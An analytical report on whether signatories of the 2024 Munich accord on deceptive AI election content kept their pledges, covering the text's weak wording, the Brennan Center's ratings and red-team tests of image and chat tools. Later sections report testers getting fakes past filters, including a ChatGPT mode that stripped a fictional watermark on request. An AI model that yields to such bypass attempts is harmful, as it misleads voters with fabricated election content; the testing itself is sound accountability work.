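# Do companies honour voluntary pledges on synthetic election content?

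## What did companies promise about synthetic election content?

Synthetic election content is images, audio or video about candidates, election officials or voting that have been made or altered with artificial intelligence, such as a cloned voice of a president or an invented photograph of someone stuffing a ballot box. Since 2018, when the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation was introduced, social media platforms and later companies that build AI tools have signed voluntary pledges to limit deceptive content of this kind. The pledge aimed most directly at AI is the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, or Munich accord, which 20 companies announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024.

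No law required the companies to sign the accord, and it sets no penalty for those that fall short. They promised less than some of its best-known supporters have assumed, so checking whether they kept their word has to start with the exact text.

### Why companies signed in early 2024

Press reports on the accord's launch repeatedly cited the same two fakes. One was a recording that began to circulate in September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the Progressive Slovakia party, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová, but the conversation never happened. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that the recording spread through social networks and chain emails and that tens of thousands of people heard it. It was hard to rebut publicly because it surfaced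 during the pre-election "silence period", when Slovak media may not discuss election developments.

Šimečka lost to Robert Fico. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) doubt that this was the first election swung by a deepfake, a possibility some newspapers had raised. Fico's supporters were often unwilling to talk to pollsters, so polls probably understated his support. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and over half already believed stories about election manipulation. The recording reached a public that was already distrustful, and the evidence that it changed the result is weak.

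The New Hampshire fake is better documented because the US communications regulator, the FCC, investigated it. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's Democratic presidential primary, voters received calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how the calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included the word "malarkey" because people associate it with Biden. An acquaintance received $150 to produce the audio with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and a calling firm then placed 9,581 calls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the misleading caller ID, which displayed a number linked to a local Democratic organiser, and not for the cloned voice as such.

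Neither fake falls neatly under the duties the companies later accepted. The accord's platform clauses cover material on the signatories' own online services, so they do not apply to telephone calls. The Slovak recording spread partly over social networks, but also by email and on the messaging app Telegram, which has not signed. In the New Hampshire case, the accord could at most have covered the tool used to make the fake, and the tool's maker, ElevenLabs, signed 26 days after the calls went out.

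The companies also faced a year in which more than 40 countries were due to vote. Congress had passed no law on AI in politics, which left the companies largely to govern themselves (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, Associated Press). But lawmakers in about 32 states had introduced bills on election deepfakes since the start of the year (Bond, 2024, *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*), and the EU was about to adopt its AI Act. The companies may have preferred a text they had written themselves, although this is an inference. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, gave a practical reason, which was that AI fakes move quickly from one platform to the next, so no company can defend against them alone.

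### Who signed

The launch press release, AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), names the 20 original signatories. They are makers of AI tools (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Adobe, Stability AI, Inflection AI, ElevenLabs), platforms that distribute content (Meta, TikTok, X, Snap, LinkedIn), and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, the chip designer Arm, the security firms McAfee and Trend Micro, and two smaller companies, Truepic and Nota. Several belong in more than one category. Google and Meta, for example, both build generators and run platforms, so different clauses bind them in each role.

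By mid-May 2024 the list of signatories had grown to 26, after Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp and TrueMedia joined. The advertising-technology firm ZEFR made it 27, the number on the Munich Security Conference's page for the accord. Some later accounts wrongly give 27 as the number at launch.

Midjourney, whose image generator was among the most popular at the time, did not sign the accord. X did, which was a surprise because Elon Musk had cut its moderation teams sharply after buying the company, and an earlier announcement of the pending accord had not mentioned X.

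Signing also commits different firms to different things, because the commitments apply only "where they are relevant" to the services a company provides. This qualification is sensible, since nobody expects Arm to take down videos, but it leaves each company to decide initially which of the eight commitments it has made.

### What the text commits them to

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) uses the term "Deceptive AI Election Content", which is narrower than synthetic election content. It means convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake or alter how candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders" look, sound or act, or that give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote. A video that cloned the face and voice of the late dictator Suharto before Indonesia's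 2024 election was synthetic election content, but the post on X disclosed that AI had made it, so it is hard to call deceptive in the accord's sense. Whether an invented photograph of an anonymous ballot-stuffer counts depends on how broadly "key stakeholders" is read, because the picture fakes no candidate or official and misstates no voting rule.

The signatories set themselves seven goals. Prevention means taking reasonable precautions against people generating such content. Provenance means providing signals that identify where content came from, "where appropriate and technically feasible". Detection means trying to find deceptive or authenticated content, and "responsive protection" means reacting swiftly and proportionately to incidents. Evaluation means learning together from what happened. The last two goals are public awareness and resilience, which includes AI literacy programmes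 and defensive tools.

The commitments proper are eight steps, which the companies undertook to follow "through 2024". The verbs deserve as much attention as the objects.

| Step | What the companies undertook | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop technology to reduce the risk, including ways to identify AI images, certify authentic content and mark AI output | "Supporting", "continuing to invest", "working toward" |
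| 2 | Assess the models in scope for the risks they present | "Assessing" |
| 3 | Find deceptive content on their platforms | "Seeking to detect" |
| 4 | Act on the content they find | "Seeking to appropriately address" |
| 5 | Share good practice, tools and technical signals with one another | "Sharing", "exploring pathways" |
| 6 | Tell the public how they deal with such content | "Providing transparency" |
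| 7 | Talk to civil society organisations and academics | "Continuing to engage" |
| 8 | Help the public understand the problem | "Supporting efforts" |

Steps 2 and 6 are the firmest because they commit companies to specific acts, assessing their models in step 2 and telling the public something in step 6. Most of the others describe an effort, and steps 1 and 7 partly describe efforts that were already under way.

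The accord's largest omission is text. A chatbot's written answer that gives a voter the wrong polling date is out of scope, while an AI-made picture of a poster with the same wrong date is in scope. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute that works on voting, objected to this gap at the time because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. The accord also excludes research models, demos, and models meant mainly for business customers. It acknowledges crude edits made without AI, which the signatories call "cheapfakes", but makes no commitment about them. It does cover open models that anyone can download, but the Brennan Center found the pledges from Meta and Stability AI unconvincing, since a developer that releases such a model cannot know who uses it or for what.

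The period covered the US presidential election of November 2024 but not the midterms of November 2026. Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), signed by 24 civil society groups in June 2026, asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the same measures for future elections. That request would make little sense if the original steps still bound anyone.

The companies also did not promise to take fakes down. O'Brien and Swenson pointed this out on the day of the launch, but the Brennan Center's early commentary listed the removal of deceptive content "when needed" among the commitments. In October 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia who had praised the accord in Munich, wrote to 25 technology companies accusing them of breaking a promise to remove AI-made election fakes or mark them plainly. He told reporters that they had "hugely failed" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner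 says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). If Warner meant the Munich accord, his charge of breach is weak, because the text contains no promise of removal and lists labelling only as something a platform "may" do, and its steps had lapsed almost two years earlier. His complaint about the companies' conduct may still be fair.

### Provenance data, watermarks, classifiers and labels

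Much of the accord turns on technical ways of telling AI content from the rest, and people often run these together.

Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how, and with what tool, someone made it. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It protects the record with a cryptographic hash and signature, as the Brussels think tank Bruegel notes in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024). The hash is a short string computed from the file, and it no longer matches if someone changes the file. The signature ties the record to whoever issued it. These protections make tampering detectable, but someone can still delete the record. The Brennan Center called the C2PA mark "trivially easy to remove in seconds", and a file without one looks like any ordinary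 file.

A watermark is part of the content itself. It can be a visible logo or a hidden pattern that only software can read, such as Google's SynthID, which the company says resists removal.

A classifier is software that uses only the picture or sound itself to estimate whether AI produced it. It works without the cooperation of the company that made the AI tool, but it sometimes mistakes real content for AI content and AI content for real.

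A label is a platform's notice to users that a post is AI-made or altered. Of the four measures, only labels and visible watermarks are designed for ordinary voters scrolling past. A platform can label only the posts it can identify as such, through a surviving mark, a classifier or the uploader's admission, and marks are often lost between the AI tool and the platform.

In March letters to technology companies, Warner (2026) said that toolmakers should attach credentials and prominent visible watermarks, and that platforms should screen uploads for these signals and use classifiers on files without them. The Munich accord names nearly all of these techniques, but as examples of what a company could do.

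### Two clauses up close

The accord comes closest to promising to mark AI content in Step 1(c), where the companies commit to "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic audio, video and images that users generate with models the accord covers.

Even if its image generator never marked a single file in 2024, a company could still say that its engineers had been working toward it. An outsider could prove a breach only by showing that no such work took place, and the evidence for that is inside the company. The words "as appropriate" give the company a second defence, since it judges what is appropriate. "Machine-readable" means that no visible notice is required. The clause also doesn't require the record to be durable, so one that disappears when someone takes a screenshot still satisfies it.

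The accord is hard to judge mostly because its promises are harder to test than, for example, a pledge that every image from a company's consumer tools would carry Content Credentials from 1 July 2024. Anyone with an account could have tested that pledge in ten minutes, but no company made it.

In Step 3, which concerns platforms, the companies commit to "seeking to detect" the distribution of deceptive content that is meant for the public and that people could mistake for real. This "might include" detection technology, reading the marks that AI companies attach, content moderation services, letting uploaders disclose their use of AI, "and/or" giving the public a way to report suspected fakes.

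Because the list is optional and its items are alternatives, a platform could plausibly claim to have complied by offering only a reporting button, or only a box for uploaders to tick to disclose AI content. Bond reported that Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI content when the companies signed, so all three had a listed measure in place. The clause sets no detection rate or deadline, so a platform could miss every fake in an election and still truthfully say it had looked for them.

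The weakness carries over into step 4, which commits companies to respond only to content "we detect". Taken literally, the two steps together require the least of the platform that looks least hard for synthetic content, which cannot be what the signatories intended in Munich.

The accord's loose wording is partly defensible. The signatories say in the text that no combination of tools can fully remove the risk, and in early 2024 they were right. Methods for identifying AI audio and video were still at an early stage, so the companies could not truthfully have promised to catch every fake. Under the accord, platforms also have to leave room for satire and political speech. Clegg said that the companies did not want to "impose a straitjacket on everybody", and a chip designer and a video app could hardly have signed the same detailed rules. These reasons explain why the accord has no single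 technical standard, but not why the companies left out things they could easily have counted, such as the number of election fakes they labelled or the share of their output that carried a mark.

### No measures, no auditor, no penalty

The signatories did not agree on a common measure of progress, appoint anyone to check it, or set consequences for failure. Step 6, on transparency, is the only commitment to give the public information, and a company can meet it by publishing its policies. In *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center identified the lack of an audit as a critical flaw. The center's scoring of the companies had to rely on their own accounts.

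Politicians at the launch still welcomed the pledge, according to remarks collected in Munich Security Conference (2024). Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, called the companies' recognition of the threat "a clear step in the right direction". Věra Jourová of the European Commission welcomed the voluntary effort but added that the Commission would insist on full compliance with the law. Unlike the American officials present, she had some law to cite. Warner was encouraged by the companies' willingness to work on provenance and watermarks.

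Bruegel made the most carefully reasoned case for the accord. It accepted that the commitments were vague and unenforceable, but called these valid criticisms "beside the point" because nobody had a complete solution, and even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections. It argued that the accord could still get competitors to cooperate and push firms with existing teams to do more. This is a good argument for signing a loose text in February 2024, but a poor one for leaving it loose afterwards, and Bruegel itself called the accord "only a start".

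Reporters and advocates were less enthusiastic. O'Brien and Swenson called the accord "largely symbolic" and suggested that its vagueness had helped to win over such a varied set of companies. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told them that the language was weaker than one might have expected, but credited the companies with a real interest in preventing the use of their tools for election fraud. The Brennan Center asked how anyone would know whether the accord was more than "PR window-dressing". It proposed that each company publish monthly reports, which would require no new technology, on its new policies, the staff and money it devoted to identifying AI content, the results of its risk assessments, and how much AI content it had removed.

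In May 2024, Senator Mark Warner sent nine questions to every signatory of the accord and gave them ten days to answer, though nothing in the accord obliged them to reply. His office's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024) reproduces the letter, in which he calls the commitments "high-level" and says the accord's impact will depend on how well the resulting measures work and how long they last.

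### Four questions to ask of a pledge

With wording like this, "did they keep the promise?" is too blunt to be much use. It breaks down into four questions:

1. Did the company report that it acted?
2. Did outsiders observe the action when they checked?
3. Did the action work?
4. Did the pledge cause it?

One kind of compliance does not imply the next. Reported compliance is the easiest to establish because it requires only the company's own statement. Observed compliance requires somebody to test the product or examine the platform, and the results can differ from what the same company reports.

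OpenAI answered all three requests for progress reports sent to signatories in 2024, and reported progress on several of its commitments. In a Brennan Center study that ran from February to August 2026, testers asked ChatGPT for a fake Homeland Security memo. One version declined, offered a copy watermarked as fictional, and refused to remove the watermark. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, the faster version removed it on request. Users could therefore get around the safeguard by switching modes. The test came after the accord's steps had expired, so it does not prove a breach, and OpenAI had closed the gap by October. But someone who read only the company's reports would not have known about the gap.

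Judging whether an action worked is even harder. A tool can mark every file it makes and still protect nobody if no platform reads the mark and no voter sees it. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of any major election by early 2025, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because the finding is equally consistent with a threat that was smaller than people feared.

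The last question, attribution, is what the companies would have done without the pledge. Bond observed at the launch that the accord largely described work already under way. According to the Brennan Center, about half of the signatories had made the same or similar promises to the Biden administration in the summer of 2023. Meta had announced a week before Munich that it would label images from the leading AI tools, using invisible markers that the industry was developing. If Meta had then labelled every such image on Facebook through 2024, it would have kept its promise, but we would have learned almost nothing about what the accord achieved.

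## What did the Munich accord's signatories say they did?

By their own accounts, the 27 signatories fully met 38% of the commitments that applied to them and partly met another 30%. On the remaining 32% they reported nothing, or nothing specific enough to count. These shares are tallied from ratings that the Brennan Center published in February 2025. The center took every company's claims as true, so the ratings describe only reported compliance, and even for that they are less reliable than the percentages suggest.

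### Three chances to report

The accord set no date or format for reporting. In practice the companies had three occasions to account for themselves.

Senator Warner's letter of 14 May 2024 asked the signatories nine questions, which covered marking AI output, labelling other people's fakes, voter education, help for journalists and election officials, detection tools, and ways for victims of impersonation to complain. His office also asked platforms whether they would join a common database of offending content. Google and X missed the 24 May deadline, replying on 3 June and 7 June. When Warner released the replies on 7 August, the news outlet MeriTalk (2024) counted 19. ElevenLabs replied a day later, while Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota never replied.

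The Brennan Center put the response rate at 85%. That matches 22 of the 26 companies Warner wrote to, if LinkedIn and GitHub count as having answered through their owner, Microsoft.

The second occasion was AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), a page on the accord's website where companies described what they had done between February and September. Each company chose which commitments to address and how much to write. Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for political stakeholders in 23 countries. LG AI Research began with ChatEXAONE, an assistant for LG's own employees that cites its sources, and argued that this supported trust and accountability in elections. Meta's entry included a change it was making that same week, which moved the "AI info" label into the post's menu for posts that AI tools had only edited and so made the label less visible.

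The center wrote that less than half of the companies contributed to this page, but its own file has entries from 14 of the 27. AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company* (2024), a version of the page without ElevenLabs's entry, has 13, which may explain the center's claim.

The third occasion was an email from the Brennan Center on 18 December 2024, which asked each company to address the numbered commitments one by one by 16 January. Twelve answered. This was the only request made after the US presidential election, so it was the best opportunity to report on the whole year, but most of the replies contain little about elections (Brennan Center, 2025). Google's answer on the Munich accord was "looks like you already have our latest update", followed by several pages about separate promises it had made to the White House in 2023. Amazon replied twelve days late, after a reminder.

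ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported on all three occasions. NetApp and ZEFR did not report on any of them. ZEFR has some excuse, since Warner's office never wrote to it. Its press page also dates the Munich Security Conference text October 2024, which suggests that the company may have joined only after the September update.

### How the center rated the replies

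The Brennan Center rated each company separately on each occasion for each of the accord's eight steps. It explained its rules in an appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It rated a step as met if the company's claims covered the whole step and described many specific actions. The center compared the claims with the example actions in the accord's text, and it was stricter where the wording was binding than where the accord only listed things a company "might" do. It rated a step as partly met if the company pointed to a broad initiative without enough detail. It rated everything else "not met or no information provided".

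The center gave a fourth rating, "not applicable", to companies whose products made a step irrelevant or that said it was. Arm received this rating on four of the eight steps. TrueMedia, which made deepfake detectors, shut down two days before the January 2025 deadline, so the center excused it from the last request.

Google's replies on public education show how much the Brennan Center's ratings depend on detail. In its June letter to Warner, Google described election information panels on several services and a €25 million contribution to media literacy, and the center rated the step as met. In its September update, Google wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, among others, and the center rated the step as partly met. The center cited the June letter as a strong example of reporting, but its brief wrongly says the €25 million went to the Global Fact Check Fund. Google wrote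 that the money had helped to launch the European Media and Information Fund, and it had announced that contribution in 2021, three years before the accord.

Finally, the center combined the three sets of ratings into a composite by keeping the best one for each step.

### Amazon's row, worked through

Amazon replied to Warner, skipped the progress update and answered the December email, so its ratings show how the composite works.

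| Step | Reply to Warner | Progress update | December request | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology | Partly met | No report | Met | Met |
| 2. Assess models | Partly met | No report | Met | Met |
| 3. Detect content | Met | No report | Not met | Met |
| 4. Address content | Met | No report | Not met | Met |
| 5. Share with industry | Partly met | No report | Partly met | Partly met |
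| 6. Tell the public | Not met | No report | Not met | Not met |
| 7. Engage outside experts | Met | No report | Partly met | Met |
| 8. Help public understanding | Not met | No report | Not met | Not met |

"No report" counts as "not met", so Amazon earned five "met" ratings out of 24 across the separate occasions and five out of eight in the composite.

Amazon's ratings on the first two steps rose from "partly" to "met" between the letter and the email. For step 1, Amazon had told Warner that its Titan image generator added invisible watermarks and that the company was working on C2PA credentials. In January 2025 it wrote that its new Nova models put invisible watermarks into images and video, and that the image model attached C2PA metadata. Amazon unveiled Nova in December 2024, about a month after the US election, so the higher rating for step 1 rests on products that voters could not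 have come across during the campaign.

The upgrade on step 2 is harder to defend. The accord asks companies to assess the risk that their models pose for deceptive election content. Amazon's email described "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" and named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with deception by the models themselves. Amazon's answer does not contain the word "election." Meta had reported extensive red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) in its September update, and the center rated the step only partly met because Meta gave no election examples. I can find no rule in the appendix that would justify rating the two companies differently.

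### The count for all 27 companies

The file contains 216 composite ratings, one for each company on each step. Of these, 75 are "met", 59 "partly met", 62 "not met" and 20 "not applicable".

| Company | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI (each) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta, TikTok (each) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ElevenLabs, Microsoft (each) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
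| Amazon | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Truepic | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Snap | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Adobe, Anthropic (each) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| IBM | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| TrueMedia | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| McAfee | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Inflection, Stability AI (each) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Arm | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| GitHub | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| LG AI Research | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Intuit | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
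| Trend Micro | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gen | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Nota | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| NetApp, ZEFR (each) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Four companies, NetApp, ZEFR, Nota and GitHub, received 30 of the 62 "not met" ratings. None of them runs a mass-market social network or a leading image generator. Among the companies whose products matter most to voters, X did worst by a wide margin. LG AI Research responded every time but received no "met" ratings.

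The steps also differ.

| Step | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not applicable | Share met, where applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 46% |
| 2. Assess models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 | 29% |
| 3. Detect content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 48% |
| 4. Address content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 5. Share with industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 33% |
| 6. Tell the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 26% |
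| 7. Engage outside experts | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 37% |
| 8. Help public understanding | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 37% |

Which step companies did worst on depends on the measure. Step 8, on public understanding, has the most outright failures. Step 2, on assessing models, has the highest failure rate, at 11 of the 21 companies it applied to. Step 6, on transparency, has the smallest share of companies that met it.

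Steps 2 and 6 are also the accord's two firmest promises. Their lower scores may reflect what Warner asked. In his nine questions, he did not ask whether a company had assessed its models, and he did not ask directly what it published about its handling of election fakes, so companies had little reason to mention either. The center's stricter standard for binding wording would also lower the scores of firm promises. The scores may therefore not mean that companies do better on promises that are too vague to break.

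Unlike Warner's questions, the December email covered every step, so its replies allow a rough check. Among the replies to Warner, 3 of the 17 companies to which step 2 applied got a "met" for it, compared with 5 of 10 among the replies to the December email. The second group was smaller and probably keener, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that part of the poor score on step 2 reflects what Warner chose to ask.

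The gaps on Step 8 can't be explained this way, because Warner's second question was about public education in countries holding elections. Amazon, Anthropic, Arm, ElevenLabs, Intuit and Stability AI all answered his letter but reported nothing on public education that the center credited. This hardly matters for Arm, but it does for ElevenLabs, whose software had been used to make the fake Biden call in New Hampshire a few months earlier.

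### Do the ratings flatter or punish?

The composite keeps the best of three ratings, which can only help a company. The effect is modest, since the replies to Warner alone produced 64 "met" ratings and the other two occasions raised the total to 75. The composite also hides any deterioration, because a company that described a good policy in May and dropped it in October would keep its rating.

Treating silence as failure has a larger effect. The center reported that 65.5% of its "not met" ratings came from companies that filed no report on that occasion, and 34.5% from companies that filed one but left the step out. A recount of the file agrees: it has 336 such ratings across the three occasions, and 220 of them come from missing reports. (This treats GitHub as silent in December, since Microsoft answered on its behalf and reported nothing specific to it.)

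The proportions reverse in the composite. Only NetApp and ZEFR filed nothing, and they account for 16 of the 62 "not met" ratings. The other 46 went to companies that reported at least once but never described anything the center could credit on that step. These omissions are more informative than the missing reports, because a company that writes several pages about its election work has had the chance to mention whatever it wants credit for.

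Even so, a company's failure to mention a step is weak evidence that it did not take it. The center rated OpenAI "not met" on step 2 for both its reply to Warner and its September update. In its answer to the December request, OpenAI described a network of outside red-teamers, tests by the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and its system cards, which are its reports on models' risks. The center then rated the step as met. OpenAI had been publishing system cards since 2023. Its rating changed because it wrote a longer answer, and without the center's December email, its composite would still show a failure on step 2.

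The center also made some slips unrelated to the rules. Google's December reply only referred back to its September update. The center had rated that update as only partly meeting step 8, but it rated the reply as meeting it. This did not change the composite, because Google's letter to Warner had already earned the higher rating.

The center reported that companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments on average, but this average seems to leave out companies that did not report. Averaging over the 48 reports that the file credits to companies gives almost exactly the same result. If each missing report counts as zero, the average falls to about 40%. The center also described the average as "effectively overlooking 2.5 commitments", but 66.4% of eight leaves 2.7 unaddressed. The 2.5 figure is about right if it counts only the commitments that applied to each company.

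I would therefore treat the 38% as a measure of what the companies documented. The share of commitments they carried out could be higher, because some did things they never wrote down, or lower, because nobody checked what they wrote.

### A strong reply and a weak one

The letters give the details behind the ratings. Isakowitz (2024), Google's vice president for government affairs in the US and Canada, answered the questions in order in a ten-page letter to Warner. He named the products whose images carried Google's SynthID watermark and the video model Google had just extended it to. He wrote that since mid-March YouTube had required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, and that on sensitive subjects such as elections "we also show a more prominent label on the video itself". Claims like these are useful because outsiders can check them.

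The letter is much weaker on results. Its many figures include 150,000 free security keys, more than 270 hacking groups under observation, and election panels that YouTube showed more than four billion times in 2020, but none counts the synthetic election content that Google found, labelled or removed. Isakowitz answered two of Warner's questions about detection by referring back to his first answer. Asked about joining a common database, he listed industry bodies to which Google belonged, without answering yes or no.

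Fernández (2024), X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, replied nearly four months after the company had pledged to seek out deceptive AI content. He wrote, "We are also exploring product interventions that would help us detect AI-generated content." X was also still developing a feature that would let users label their own AI posts. The center accepted X's rules against misleading synthetic media as meeting step 4 but gave the company no credit for steps 1, 2 and 5.

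Much of Fernández's letter is about Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections that X displays under a post if contributors who usually disagree find them helpful. Some of these notes attach to an image or video and reappear wherever someone posts it again. He reported about 3,500 such notes, appearing on more than 331,000 posts.

I think the ratings are too low for this part of the letter. X publishes the notes and the code that ranks them, so outsiders can check the claim without X's help. Google did not make that possible for anything in its ten pages. But X's notes cover every kind of misleading media, including old war footage and video game clips, and Fernández did not say what share concerned AI fakes. The accord also asked platforms to look for fakes themselves, and later corrections by volunteers are a poor substitute for that.

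None of the 14 entries in the September update includes a count of election fakes, although TikTok's refers readers to a separate page with information on its removals. Companies mostly counted their own activity, such as trainings held, members recruited to a standards group, and people reached by an awareness campaign. Microsoft's campaigns outside the US reached more than 350 million people and drew almost three million "engagements", or fewer than one for every 100 people reached.

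TikTok came closest to reporting a result. It told the center that, of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules in the third quarter of 2024, it had found over 97% before any user reported them. The figure counts only videos that TikTok removed, so it doesn't show how many fakes went unnoticed by both TikTok and its users. It also covers all violations of those rules, whether or not AI was involved.

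### Warner's verdict in August 2024

Warner published the replies with a statement, *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024). He thanked the companies for "thoughtful engagement" and accepted that many had clear policies against misuse. His main complaint was that enforcement showed "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing". He also thought companies had focused on national regulators and legislators and neglected local media and election officials, who would be the first to deal with a fake in their area. He thought few companies gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it. With fewer than 100 days until the presidential election, he was most worried that the companies had no robust, standardised way to share information about fakes with one another.

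Warner's reading differs from the center's on one point. He credited many of the companies with red-teaming and other tests before release. From the same letters, the center rated only three companies (Anthropic, ElevenLabs and Google) as having met the step on assessing models, and four more as having partly met it. Most likely, Warner was crediting safety testing in general, while the center was usually looking for tests tied to elections. If so, Warner's reading is more generous than the center's, which is closer to what the accord says.

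Warner complained that companies said too little about how they enforced their published policies and devoted too little to enforcing them. The center's ratings tend to obscure this problem because the center compared replies with the accord's list of example actions, so a published policy could count heavily towards a "met" on step 4.

### What the center recommended

The Brennan Center concluded that voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable rules, and made four proposals for any later accord. The accord should specify what companies must report and how outsiders can verify it. Signatories should pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by a board of experts from universities and civil society. Nonprofits and researchers should help write the accord and regularly evaluate the companies. Journalists, academics and the public should monitor the companies, so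 that a company that breaks a promise damages its reputation.

The audit fund is the most substantial of these, because it would end the reliance on the companies' own accounts. Sharing the fund would also make it harder for one company to choose a friendly auditor. But contributions would be voluntary, and the 15 of 27 signatories that didn't answer the center's email seem unlikely to pay for an inspection.

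An auditor would also need a standard to audit against, and "seeking to detect" does not provide one. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025), published the same week, criticised the accord mainly for its lack of concrete benchmarks. It also compared the accord's transparency clause unfavourably with the Santa Clara Principles, a set of disclosure practices for social media companies. Those principles call for figures on how often a company enforces each policy and how accurate its automated decisions are. The article also urged companies to keep their safety teams staffed between elections and to give independent researchers better access to data.

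I would put the benchmarks before the audit. If companies had published counts of labelled fakes and error rates for their detection tools, the center could have compared TikTok with X directly, and auditors would have had specific figures to check. Without those figures, auditors would have had only the letters the center read and somewhat better access to the people who wrote them.

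## Do AI tools still produce convincing election fakes?

The company reports scored by the Brennan Center cannot show how a tool responds to a request for a fake photograph of ballot-stuffing. Between early 2024 and October 2026, four groups tested tools by asking them for election fakes, and each time at least some of the tools produced them.

### Where a tool can stop a fake

The maker of an image, voice or video tool can try to prevent misuse in four ways. It can refuse the request or alter the output, for instance by drawing a cartoon instead of the requested photograph. It can also mark the output so that others can recognise it later, and act against the accounts of users who keep trying.

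The Munich accord covers these measures unevenly. Step 1 addresses marking directly, with a promise to work toward machine-readable information. Refusing and altering fall under step 1's general undertaking to develop technology that reduces the risk, and assessing models under step 2 should show a company where it needs them. But none of the eight steps requires a tool to refuse anything, and precautions against generating fakes appear only among the accord's goals. Action against accounts is covered least well. Step 4 concerns content on platforms, so for a company that only makes a generator, the nearest provision is step 5, on sharing signals with other firms.

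OpenAI had made a firmer promise on its own, which anyone with an account could test. In January 2024 it announced that its image generator, DALL·E, would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*.

### The baseline in early 2024

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, published its test within weeks of the Munich announcement, so the test works better as a baseline than as a check on the accord. Its researchers wrote 40 requests about the US presidential election, half about Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations and half about election fraud or voter intimidation. They tried each request on four image tools, for a total of 160 runs.

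Each run had two rounds, a plain request followed by an attempt to get past the tool's filters. Three researchers judged the results. A run counted as a failure if either round produced a picture that matched the request, that at least two researchers found realistic, and that at least two thought could mislead. The tools failed in 41% of runs. The counts below are calculated from the group's percentages.

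| Tool (maker) | Voting, 20 requests | Candidates, 20 requests | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 13 | 13 | 26 (65%) |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 15 | 0 | 15 (38%) |
| DreamStudio (Stability AI) | 8 | 6 | 14 (35%) |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 11 | 0 | 11 (28%) |
| All four | 47 of 80 (59%) | 19 of 80 (24%) | 66 of 160 (41%) |

Microsoft and OpenAI blocked every picture of a candidate, so on this test OpenAI kept its January promise. Both did far worse at blocking pictures about voting, possibly because a filter that looks for politicians would not catch a picture of discarded ballots. Such a picture is also harder to rebut than a fake of Biden, because it shows no identifiable person who could deny it.

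The scores don't reflect some differences between the tools. ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic picture in the first round, so all 11 of its failures came after the researchers set out to defeat its filters. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, and it scored as well as it did partly because its pictures contained obvious errors.

The group was less clear about whether the companies had broken their own rules. It accused them of failing to enforce their policies but also wrote that the voting images "did not appear to violate the platforms' policies". The accusation holds for OpenAI, at least, because the OpenAI rule that the group quotes mentions ballot boxes.

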